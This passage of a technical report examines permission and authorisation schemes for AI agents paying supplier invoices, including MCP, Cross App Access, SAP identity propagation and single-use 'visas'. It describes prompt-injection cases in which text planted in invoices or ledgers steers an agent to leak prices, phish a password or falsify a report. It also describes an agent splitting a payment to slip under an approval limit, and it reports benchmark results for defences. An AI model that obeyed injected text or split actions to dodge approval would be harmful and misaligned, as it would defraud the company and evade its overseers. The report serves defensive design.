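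*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes chains that do cross such boundaries, for people rather than companies. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and that agent gives a flight agent $1,500 to reserve seats. The airline checks that each step in the chain only narrows the authority. When the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator cancels the reservation tokens and issues new ones for the exact purchases. The traveller can stop everything by revoking the first token.

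The emergency stop works only if the airline checks the token's status online, which adds a delay that Subramanian and Sengupta consider acceptable. If the airline and the hotel each check only their own chain, neither can tell whether the coordinator has handed out more than $5,000 in total.

Their approach suits a traveller who has no corporate system to authorise the agents. Madhira's advice seems better for companies, which have such systems and can also manage connections between their applications centrally. For INV-4471, the supplier needs only the money and the invoice number, and none of the buyer's authority.

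## What do current standards and enterprise products provide?

A company can assemble most of the identity side of a visa system from published standards and existing products. It can give the accounts-payable agent its own login, restrict the agent's token to one application, and have a separate server issue that token. But no standard or product covered here both ties a permission to the payment of INV-4471 and limits it to one use, so the company has to build that part itself.

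### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. The agent's software contains an MCP *client*, which sends requests to MCP *servers*. Each server offers tools for tasks such as looking up an invoice or creating a payment.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the section of the specification that covers permissions, makes authorisation optional. A server reached over the web should follow a set of OAuth rules, while a server running on the agent's own machine should take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. An agent that can read those settings can take the credentials and bypass the tool.

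When a web server requires authorisation, the usual sequence is:

1. The client calls the payments server without a token.
2. The server refuses and tells the client how to find its authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens. It should also name the scopes that the call needs.
3. The client opens a browser window, where the user authorises the request.
4. The authorisation server issues a token for the payments server, and the client sends it with every later call.
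5. The payments server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this server.

The last check matters because a server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the agent also uses a calendar tool from a dishonest company, that company can't use the agent's calendar token to access the payments server.

The token is much less precise about what the agent may do at the payments server. It is a bearer token with scopes, so anyone who holds it can use it for any payment the scope allows. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's access design from the network company Cloudflare, notes that MCP's authorisation layer does not set a policy for each tool or its arguments. The tool server or the software around the agent has to set those policies.

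Scopes can also accumulate during a task. Suppose the agent has a token for reading invoices and then tries to make a payment. The server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client should request a new token with

new scopes = scopes already requested ∪ scopes named in the refusal

This "step-up" lets the agent keep its read access, but the agent's authority grows as the work continues, which is the reverse of attenuation. The specification lets a server choose the required scopes based on a request's arguments, so a payments server could require a scope for INV-4471 alone. However, the server's developer would have to invent that scope, and the token could still be reused until it expired.

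The current MCP revision, dated 28 July 2026, made six changes to authorisation. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. One helps a client that uses several authorisation servers detect a response from the wrong one. The client records which server it sent the user to and compares this with the server named in the response. According to the specification, authorisation servers should include their name but don't yet have to, and a later revision is expected to require it. These changes help a client and a server establish which tokens to trust, but they don't reduce what a trusted token allows.

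### Cross App Access, step by step

Under MCP's standard rules, each employee has to authorise each server separately. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant moves that decision to the company's administrators. Okta, which sells login services to companies, markets it as *Cross App Access*, and MCP includes it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent looks up orders in a cloud purchasing application that another company runs. An employee starts the agent, and the process is:

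1. The employee signs in through the company's *identity provider*, the service that handles staff logins. The agent's software receives an identity token, which states who signed in.
2. The software sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the purchasing application. This step uses token exchange.
3. The identity provider checks whether an administrator has approved the access and which scopes apply. If so, it issues a signed assertion for the purchasing application's authorisation server.
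4. The software presents the assertion to that server.
5. The server validates the assertion and issues its own access token.
6. The software uses the access token to call the purchasing application.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes the assertion as a way to ask the company whether the agent may use a particular remote server. The company's identity provider determines whether it may, and the application's server determines what its own token allows, so the issuer is separate from the agent. But neither server checks whether the company should pay INV-4471, and the final token is an ordinary access token that the agent can use many times.

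Central control makes it easier to withdraw access. The Agentic AI Foundation says the extension can apply a company's access policies as employees join, change departments and leave. If the finance manager leaves, the identity provider can refuse her agent's next request for an assertion. An access token that the purchasing application has already issued may keep working until it expires, unless the application also receives notice that she has left.

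The Model Context Protocol project advertises a "zero-touch setup", in which the servers an employee needs connect at first login. This spares employees consent screens that they might approve without reading. However, an agent that needs only the purchasing application today may start with access to everything its user has, so the company should still restrict each agent to the servers its job requires.

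*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the MCP extension was stable. The underlying grant is less settled. According to gentic.news, the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, adopted the grant in September 2025. But *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still called it an emerging standard.

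Some products already use the extension. WorkOS lists Okta as the only identity provider supported at launch, and names Anthropic's Claude and version 1.123 of the code editor VS Code among the programs that can connect. It also lists connections from Claude to ten applications, including Asana, Figma, Notion and Slack, with Exa, Miro and Zoom to follow. None of these is a supplier-payment system. Atlassian, also on the list, describes its support as a private beta, so a company should check with each application's vendor before relying on the list.

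### Transaction tokens and the status of drafts

After the gateway accepts a payment, the request may pass through a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. *OAuth transaction tokens* are a proposed way to carry a signed description of the request through these services. The ledger could then read the original details from the token, without relying on the fraud-check service to report them correctly. NIST describes the specification as work on carrying authorisation context between people and agents, and on narrowing authority as it is passed on.

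A transaction token could carry the number and amount of invoice INV-4471 to every internal service. It could not replace a single-use visa, because several services have to accept the same token in turn. Each service would also have to compare these details with the action it was about to take.

Much of the work on agent permissions exists only as *Internet-Drafts*. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it. An individual draft usually has its author's name near the start of its file name. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes over the text and the file name begins with `draft-ietf`. The group can still change the draft heavily or abandon it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them. Finished documents appear in the RFC series, although some RFCs, like the JSON scheme described earlier, are only informational.

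MCP itself follows an unfinished standard, version 13 of the working group's draft of OAuth 2.1. A company can reasonably use that draft because it mostly consolidates established practice, but an individual draft with a new design is riskier to adopt.

Das's *Computation Is Not Authority* and D. Hardt's AAuth are among the riskier proposals to build on. *Computation Is Not Authority* describes single-use permissions that come close to execution visas. AAuth is an individual draft that had reached version 9 by July 2026. According to Silverlock, it gives each running copy of an agent its own identity and covers tool permissions, audit and optional "missions". These ideas may be useful, but a company that builds on either draft will probably have to revise its software, and its suppliers may not support the same version.

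### NIST's recommendations

NIST began work on agents' permissions in February 2026 with a request for comments, but has not issued a standard. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company could grant an agent only the access it needs when those needs can't be fully predicted.

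The concept paper lists possible building blocks, including MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems, which would help when a company retires an agent. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not settle how the company should treat an unfamiliar supplier's agent that tries to change INV-4471.

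NIST's August post is firmer, advising companies to give each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, and to link these to the person or system that operates it. Employees should not share their passwords with agents. Tokens should be short-lived, tightly scoped and restricted to the intended recipient, and DPoP can limit the harm if a token is stolen. The post also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, for cases where scopes are too coarse, and AuthZEN, a common interface that lets a gateway query an outside decision point.

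The post warns of approval fatigue and of a risk in MCP's *elicitation* feature, which lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. If text injected into an invoice made the agent ask the finance manager for her bank password, and she supplied it, the agent could act as her and bypass the gateway. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for sensitive information, but that warning would not prevent a misleading request like this one.

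*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Under these tenets, each agent should have an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should remain separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it can't alter.

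These principles fit an execution visa well, but they don't specify one. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for 10 November, covers the feedback and next steps. Neither the concept paper nor the August post settles how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action.

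### Carrying an employee's identity into SAP

SAP makes software that many large companies use for accounting and supplier payments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says many early agent projects sent every request through one shared SAP account. The SAP software then couldn't identify the employee behind a request or apply that employee's permissions.

AWS documents a way to preserve an employee's identity through to SAP. The employee signs in to Amazon Quick, an AI assistant, through Microsoft Entra ID, which manages company logins. Quick sends the resulting token to an AWS service that hosts the SAP connector. The service validates the token and exchanges it at Entra ID for one meant for SAP. SAP checks the new token's issuer, intended recipient and signature, then uses the email address in it to find the employee's SAP account.

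With this setup, when the warehouse clerk asks an agent to speed up a payment, SAP applies the clerk's permissions and refuses if the clerk can't make payments. The connector doesn't need a stored SAP password. It does store a secret for exchanging tokens at Entra ID, but each exchange also requires a user's token, so a thief with only the secret could not act as the finance manager.

The design offers less protection when the finance manager herself starts the agent and an invoice misleads it. The agent can then use any of her SAP permissions that the connector makes available. The token's scope, `sap_access`, does not specify an invoice or an amount, and an administrator consents to it once for all users. The connector has separate settings for reading, creating, updating and deleting records, and AWS's sample configuration turns them all on. A company should enable only reading for an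 agent that gathers evidence about invoices.

SAP's audit log names the employee, which is clearly better than a shared account. But the log alone doesn't show whether she or the agent clicked the button. An auditor would have to match the SAP entry with AWS's separate log. As with impersonation, one agent could get around the maker-checker rule by acting for two employees.

SAP has its own gateway and identity services for this pattern. AWS describes a route through SAP's Integration Suite, where SAP's API management service passes on the user's identity, a process SAP calls *principal propagation*. A company could put its payment checks at such a gateway, but principal propagation does not perform them.

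Microsoft also offers Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in the company directory. That could supply the agent's name missing from SAP's log. The AWS instructions do not use it, so a company would have to work out how to get both identities into the payment record.

The AWS connector is available to deploy, and its instructions include a template and working commands. The suggested test only retrieves open sales orders. It can confirm that SAP recognises the right employee but doesn't test what happens when an agent tries to make a payment it shouldn't.

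### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's design comes closest to exact-action binding. He calls it a reference architecture, not a detailed technical specification, so it is a plan for building a system rather than a complete product.

The design starts by setting the most an agent may do during one task, which Silverlock calls its *capability ceiling*. An approved template might allow an agent to read three database tables for ten minutes. The system combines this with other limits:

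ceiling = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority

The data owner can restrict the agent's access further. The agent can't raise its access limit while it works, even through MCP's step-up process, so this design keeps it from accumulating scopes.

For each action, trusted software writes out the complete request, including the arguments and recipient, and freezes it. The decision point authorises that version, and the same software carries it out. Injected text therefore could not change the account number for INV-4471 between the decision and the payment. This gives the same protection as an action digest but doesn't need a portable visa, because the frozen request never returns to the agent. A separate gateway, or one at another company, would still need signed evidence of the decision.

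The design also does not limit each payment to a single authorisation. Every action gets a new decision, so the agent could propose INV-4471 twice and receive two approvals. To prevent this, the company's policy would need a rule against duplicate invoices, backed by a shared record that is updated with each decision.

The most original part is the *Trust Ratchet*, which removes permissions as a task goes on and never restores them. Silverlock gives the example of a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. The agent starts with access to the report, the ledgers, a support service and an internal finance channel. When the report arrives, the software withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has removed access to the processor and the support service.

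One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the tool call fails because the agent no longer has permission. A direct network connection to the support service also fails. The agent can still post its summary to the finance channel, in a fixed format that doesn't allow free text.

A company could use the same idea with supplier mail. Once the accounts-payable agent has opened a message from outside, the system could remove the agent's permission to send files elsewhere. The agent would still have to propose payments to do its job, so each payment would need its own check. Silverlock acknowledges that the ratchet will block some harmless work and can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls.

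Shared agents remain a problem in this design. Suppose the finance manager asks an agent about confidential supplier prices, and a clerk then asks it a related question. If the agent answers from the same conversation, it may reveal prices that the clerk isn't allowed to see. According to Silverlock, a complete solution probably can't be built today. A company can avoid the problem by keeping separate sessions for people with different permissions, but it loses some shared context.

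The activity log records who started each task, what the agent requested, the decision and the outcome. The components that enforce the rules write the entries, so the log does not rely on the agent's own report of its actions. The log is append-only, but only the storage system can provide evidence of tampering. The entries would need signatures to serve as receipts.

### Assembling a visa for INV-4471

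Suppose the example company uses SAP and Entra ID. It could combine the available parts as follows:

1. **Read the evidence.** A clerk signs in and starts the agent. The agent reads the order and delivery record through AWS's connector, with all the settings for changing records turned off.
2. **Propose the payment.** The company runs an MCP server with a single tool, `propose_payment`. The agent's token lets it submit a proposal but not pay anyone.
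3. **Decide.** The server sends the proposal to a policy engine through AuthZEN. The policy requires approval for this amount, so the finance manager confirms it with a passkey.
4. **Issue the visa.** An OAuth server that supports Rich Authorization Requests signs a five-minute token containing the invoice, amount and account. DPoP ties it to the agent's key.
5. **Pay.** A company-built gateway compares the token with the payment, claims the single use, rechecks the policy and posts the payment to SAP.
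6. **Record the outcome.** The gateway signs a receipt and stores it outside the agent's reach.

Steps 1 to 4 mostly use existing parts, although someone has to configure them and write the payment tool. Steps 5 and 6 need much more new code. OAuth can carry the payment's details, but the gateway has to enforce them.

The assembly also brings two good practices into conflict. AWS recommends that SAP receive requests under the employee's own name. A visa system needs the gateway to be the agent's only route to payment, which is easiest if the gateway has its own SAP account and the agent has no token that can create payments. SAP's log would then name the gateway, so the company should write the visa number and the approver's name into the payment record. Preventing the agent from paying through the manager's account seems worth losing the log entry under the employee's name.

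The company must still build or commission the fixed payment format, the gateway's comparison, the shared single-use record, the live checks on disputes and bank accounts, recovery from lost replies, the approval screen and the signed receipts. Its administrators must also close the agent's other routes to payment.

For a company handling 40 invoices a week, a visa system may take more work than the agent saves. The company could instead let the agent prepare payments and have the finance manager release them through SAP's existing maker-checker controls. She would have to inspect each payment, or a batch that shows every line, and the agent must have no access to her login. A visa system makes more sense when many small payments can go ahead without a person's approval, or when agents act on several systems that lack a good approval process.

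### What is documented, planned or absent

In the table, "documented" means a published specification or product guide describes the feature for current use. "Planned" means it appears in a draft or proposed design. The SAP column describes AWS's connection through Entra ID.

| Part of a visa system | MCP authorisation | Cross App Access | Transaction tokens | SAP through AWS | Cloudflare's model |
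|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Documented for the client software | Documented for the client software | Planned | Absent from SAP's log, which names the user | Planned |
| Limited scope | Documented | Documented | Planned | Documented, through the user's SAP permissions | Planned |
| Exact-action binding | Absent | Absent | Planned in part: the token carries details that each service must compare | Absent | Planned, through a frozen request |
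| Single use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Prompt revocation | Absent: depends on the authorisation server | Documented for new access; existing tokens may last until expiry | Absent: relies on short expiry | Documented in part: SAP applies the user's own permissions | Planned, through the Trust Ratchet |
| Separate issuer | Documented as an option | Documented | Planned | Documented | Planned |
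| Signed receipt | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent: SAP keeps an audit log | Absent: the design has an activity log |

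## What can still go wrong when every visa is valid?

Even if the company builds the missing parts and they all work, a payment with a valid visa can still do harm in five ways that a stricter signature check would not prevent. The policy may allow something harmful, the evidence behind the decision may be false, the action may do more than described, several allowed actions may add up to a forbidden one, or an intruder may control the issuer.

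### A harmful payment that the policy allows

Suppose invoice INV-4471 is genuine, the goods have arrived and the finance manager has approved the payment. The supplier allows 60 days to pay, but the agent pays on Wednesday, and on Friday the company can't pay its staff. No rule mentioned payment dates, so the decision point allowed the payment and every later check passed. KedgeFlow likewise carried out a harmful action when its policy permitted one.

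Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, define this failure for an action α. The target system's access check R accepts the action, but the action lies outside what the owner intends, I:

R(α) = Valid, while α ∉ I

One proposal is to evaluate each action against three sets of rules: the permissions delegated to the agent, the owner's own signed rules, and a contract stating what the action changes on the target system. The strictest result applies, so a broad permission can't override the owner's demand for a review. This sensibly separates the finance department's expectations from the technical permissions. But software can enforce only the expectations that somebody has written down. Because nobody wrote a rule about wages, it can't enforce the department's expectations about them.

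The best response is to look for missing rules before they cost money. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, recommend running a new policy in "flag-only" mode, where it logs its decisions without enforcing them, and checking those decisions against a representative sample of agent activity. The example company could run its policy over last year's payments and ask the finance staff which of the allowed payments they would have stopped. This won't reveal kinds of mistakes that have never happened, so a limit on total spending is still useful.

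*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated the effect of missing rules when an attacker fully controls the agent. On a scale of 0 to 10, average harm was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. In the 80% case, adding human review whenever the agent had read untrusted data reduced average harm from 1.62 to 0.80. With no rules, harm was 10 with or without review. The severity scale and the reviewer's error rate are assumptions, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

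### False evidence

Suppose somebody signs for a delivery of empty boxes. The decision point finds a matching order, a delivery record and the correct account, and the company pays €18,400 for goods it never received.

Tracking where each fact came from, as AgentCap does with account numbers, prevents some frauds of this kind. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes software that accepts a payee only if it came from the bill the user named. This check catches a substituted account, but it can't establish that the bill is genuine.

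*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, distinguishes evidence from authority. If a user has permitted an agent to write to Alice, a trusted directory can supply her address. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, the agent would need a new permission, which a document can't grant. Restricting the format of a source's answers doesn't solve this, because a single "yes" to "is this draft approved for release?" can lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company. The company should therefore record which decisions each source may influence. For example, an agent may use a delivery record to confirm that goods arrived, but never to change an account number.

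The best defence against the empty boxes is a second source that the same person can't alter, such as a stock count. Permission checks alone can't help. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) left two attacks out of their tests of *Progent*, a system that controls agents' tool calls, because the attacks steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the information doesn't need to inject instructions, and that even a person couldn't detect the deception. It is fair to exclude such attacks from a test of permissions, but a company that pays invoices still has to deal with the risk.

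### An action that does more than its description states

Suppose the payment system's vendor releases an update. The `create_payment` operation takes the same fields as before but now sends every payment as an instant transfer, which reaches the supplier's bank within seconds and is much harder to recall. When the finance manager approved the payment, she expected to be able to stop it until the evening. The digest still matches because the request hasn't changed.

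Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while keeping its name and arguments. They also show how a restriction can disappear between components. A user permits an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the issuer turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. Approval tokens that don't cover the request, like those in Shi and Mou's simulated office, allow a similar failure.

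To rule out both problems, let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those controls make possible. A translation α expresses these effects in the policy's terms. The system preserves the policy if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. An exact visa preserves the payee and the amount as far as the gateway. The translation still depends on somebody knowing what the payment system does with the request.

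Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources an operation may use, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. The decision point would compare this list with the policy. It would allow harm if a contract omitted an effect, and block useful work if a contract listed impossible effects. They suggest combining program analysis, sandbox trials and version comparisons to keep contracts accurate, but they haven't tested the idea. For supplier payments, the company could refuse visas after any version change until an employee has reviewed the release and tested it with a €1 payment to one of the company's own accounts.

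### Two payments of €9,200

Suppose the company raises its limit so that payments under €10,000 need no second approver. A payment of €18,400 still needs the finance manager's approval. If the agent proposes two payments of €9,200 instead, the decision point allows each one, the issuer signs two visas, and the supplier receives the full sum without it.

An attacker might split a payment to avoid approval, but so might an agent that tries again after a delay. From two requests, it can learn that €18,400 needs approval and €9,200 does not. A duplicate check that compares whole payments would catch the second €9,200 payment, but not a split into €9,100 and €9,300.

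The simplest fix is to apply the limit to the invoice's total, which the decision point can look up. Both payments then need approval. However, a dishonest supplier can send two invoices for €9,200 each, and checking them individually won't show that they are connected. Catching this requires the limit on each supplier's total described earlier, so the decision point must also check past payments.

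Kaptein and colleagues call such rules policies on paths. A path P is the sequence of steps that an agent has completed, and each step records its type, its input and its output. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only A and the type of s\*. An exact visa also fixes the details of s\*, but it contains no record of the path.

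For the divided payment, let T be the total already paid to this supplier, or reserved for it, in the past 30 days without a second approver. The rule returns

π = 1 if T + amount(s\*) ≥ €10,000 and nobody has approved s\*, and 0 otherwise

The first payment brings the sum to €9,200, so the rule returns 0. The second brings it to €18,400, so the rule returns 1 and the payment goes to the finance manager. Half the money has left by then, so the company should also keep the check on the invoice's total. An honest supplier that bills €4,000 a week would also reach the limit with its third invoice. A shorter period would cause fewer unnecessary approvals but make it easier to avoid the rule by spreading payments out.

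### What history the decision point must keep

Checking most path rules doesn't require the whole path. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a short record for each task and updating it at every step with facts such as the most sensitive data read so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps. The payment rule also requires a total for each supplier. That total belongs in Σ, because otherwise two agents could each pay €9,200 and neither agent's path would show the other's payment.

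The timing of updates also matters. Kaptein and colleagues describe a product from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, in which copies of Σ may briefly differ. They acknowledge that the product can therefore miss violations when many agents act at once. For payments, the decision point should reserve the money as it checks the total, as it would when checking the paying account's balance.

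When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten rules each return 0.05, v is about 0.40, so the system might stop an action that every rule scores as low risk. The formula gives a true probability only if the rules are independent, and two rules that depend on the same fact will count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues concede that current scores indicate severity and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations, and they present no experiments. Rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid the problem, and they are enough for the supplier total.

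### Permission to read plus permission to send

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has permission to read the company's price agreements and to email registered suppliers about their invoices. INV-4471 contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier the prices that the company pays other suppliers. The agent opens the price file and emails the supplier, with a valid visa for each step. Neither permission was wrong by itself, but together they let the agent leak the company's prices.

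A path rule can stop this, but crudely. Kaptein and colleagues score any external message by taking the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read during the task and dividing it by the maximum possible sensitivity. Once the agent has opened a top-secret file, it can't email anybody, even to confirm that an invoice has arrived.

*Information-flow control* is more precise because it follows the data. Each piece of data has a label listing who may read it, and anything made from two pieces keeps only the readers they have in common:

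readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The company and the supplier may both read INV-4471, but only the company may read the price file. Only the company may therefore read an email that draws on both, so the software blocks that email from going to the supplier. It allows an email based only on the invoice. A separate *integrity* label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, so that untrusted text can't determine who gets paid.

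These labels are hard to maintain inside a language model, which mixes everything it reads. CaMeL, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, therefore separates planning from data processing. One model plans from the user's request, a quarantined model handles untrusted documents, and an ordinary program tracks which values depend on which and checks them at each tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as much text.

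Information can also leak without anyone copying it. If the agent emails the supplier only when a rival's price is lower, the supplier can infer the lower price from receiving the email. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two indirect leaks in the system it proposes, one of them through an error that an attacker could trigger. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for example when a user pastes in text from an outsider and the software treats it as the user's own.

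Accounts payable is also difficult because the amount on an invoice always comes from an outsider, so a strict integrity rule would block every payment. A trusted check, such as a match with the purchase order, has to endorse the amount first. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field, since current systems often fall back on asking the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

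Choosing a different plan can avoid the conflict altogether. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent look for a plan π that does the job well enough and whose required permissions A(π) fit within those already granted, G:

A(π) ⊆ G

Asking a supplier about its own invoice doesn't require the price file, so the company can withhold that file from the agent that writes the emails.

### An intruder at the issuer

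An intruder who copies the issuer's signing key can sign a visa that pays €18,400 into his own account. The signature, digest and expiry time all pass verification. A five-minute lifetime doesn't help, because he can sign another visa whenever he likes. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody steals the signing keys, as designs of this kind usually must.

The best defence is to make one stolen key insufficient. For large payments, the gateway can require a second signature from an issuer with different administrators. It can also fetch the decision record instead of trusting the visa's reference to it. If the intruder also controls the decision point, however, the record will exist and look genuine. The company then needs a control outside the visa system, such as a daily limit at its bank that none of its own software can raise. A limit of €50,000 caps the loss at that amount per day, so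 the total depends on how quickly somebody notices.

The company also has to be able to replace the key quickly. Every gateway must reject visas signed with the old key, including legitimate visas that agents haven't used yet, which the issuer must sign again after checking their decision records. Rehearsing this is worthwhile because a gateway that someone forgets to update will keep accepting the intruder's visas.

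### Four families of mechanism and what each assumes

Zhou and Zhang sort the available mechanisms into four families and state what each depends on. Their dependencies correspond closely to the five failures.

| Family | What it does for INV-4471 | What it depends on | Failure if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Turns the finance department's wishes into rules | The rules express what the company means, and the facts they use are correct | A harmful payment is within policy, or false evidence satisfies the rules |
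| Identity and delegation | Links the payment to the agent and the finance manager | The sources of identity are trustworthy, and components interpret a permission in the same way | A stolen issuer key produces genuine-looking authority |
| Action and resource enforcement | Checks the payment before it reaches the payment system | The check covers every route and relevant event, and the company knows what each tool does | The payment has an unexpected effect, or the agent splits it |
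| Information-flow control | Stops other suppliers' prices from reaching this supplier | Labels are accurate, and the rules for releasing data are sound | Two permitted steps leak the prices |

Execution visas belong mainly to the second and third families, so adding fields to a visa does little to help a company with incomplete rules or incorrect records.

### Tests against prompt injection

Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect automatically, while changes that widen them need approval. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request to imitate a careless user.

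The tests used two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, messaging, travel and office tools, and ASB has ten scenarios with five styles of attack. The table also includes a test of *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. That paper reports results for only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks in each condition.

| Test | Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the checks | User tasks completed, without → with |
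|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| Progent, repeated by Narisetty and colleagues on part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | Down 2.0 percentage points |
| *aiAuthZ*, AgentDojo banking tasks | Two models from 2026 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
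| Aljumaily and colleagues, 13 tasks of their own | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% → 1.3% | 50% → 71% |
| Aljumaily and colleagues, the same tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 7.7% | 99% → 99% |

The checks work, but how much they prevent depends on what they examine. Aljumaily and colleagues' figures in the table are for permissions tied to each task. When they checked only whether the agent was allowed to use the tool, 42% of attacks on the smaller model and 67% on the larger one still succeeded. They also wrote 33 variants of forbidden calls, such as an email with an extra recipient. A list of permitted tools let through 27 of them, simple argument checks 18, more careful argument checks 6, and task-based permissions 1.

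The attacks that still succeeded on the larger model all came from one task, where the attack worked every time. The user had asked for a status report, and the injected text made the agent write a false one. No permission check would have caught this, because the agent was allowed to write the report. This is another case of the false-evidence problem.

All the figures in the table come from fixed attacks written without knowledge of the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers who adapted to the defence broke twelve systems, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the systems had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Those systems relied on the model to resist attacks or on software to recognise malicious text. A fixed rule on payments should be harder to get around, but that needs testing.

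Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent, including hidden instructions for the policy-writing model to allow every tool, and the success rate rose only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues disguised the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the fixed version, perhaps because the gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. They didn't try an attack that used only actions the agent was already allowed to take, such as splitting a payment, and they name this as the next test to run. Aljumaily and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker only in simulation.

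The averages in Narisetty and colleagues' test also understate the risk, because they include office tasks on which no attack succeeded even without Progent. On the remaining tasks, the attack success rate fell from about 39% without Progent to 6% with it. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds related tools, and their report has not been peer reviewed.

None of these tests used a company's live systems. Shi and colleagues came closest by connecting Progent to real agent software, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, but the bank accounts and inboxes were simulated. About 1% of attacks succeeded in that test too.

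### Blocked work, delay and upkeep

With newer models, a gateway's benefit can be harder to see than the legitimate work it blocks. Both models in the *aiAuthZ* test resisted every attack even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted, but it also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of honest tasks completed fell to 80%. An accounts-payable agent regularly has to pay new suppliers, so employees need a quick way to verify and register them.

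Aljumaily and colleagues found the opposite with their smaller model. It completed more honest tasks with the checks in place, because they stopped unauthorised actions that the model tried to take by mistake. A company choosing between a cheap model with strict checks and a better model with looser ones should test both on its own invoices.

Most of the delay comes from using language models to write or revise the rules. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues found that ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. The rules for supplier payments change little from week to week, so the company can write them once and avoid most of this delay.

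Somebody still has to maintain those rules. If the policy wrongly stops 2% of the 40 weekly invoices, an employee has to investigate roughly one a week. At 20%, the employee would have eight to investigate, and the finance department would soon ask for looser rules. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates in which a compliance officer fills in limits and categories without programming. They also warn that a policy change affects every agent at once, so a mistake in one threshold could stop all payments or release too many.

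### When the decision point is down

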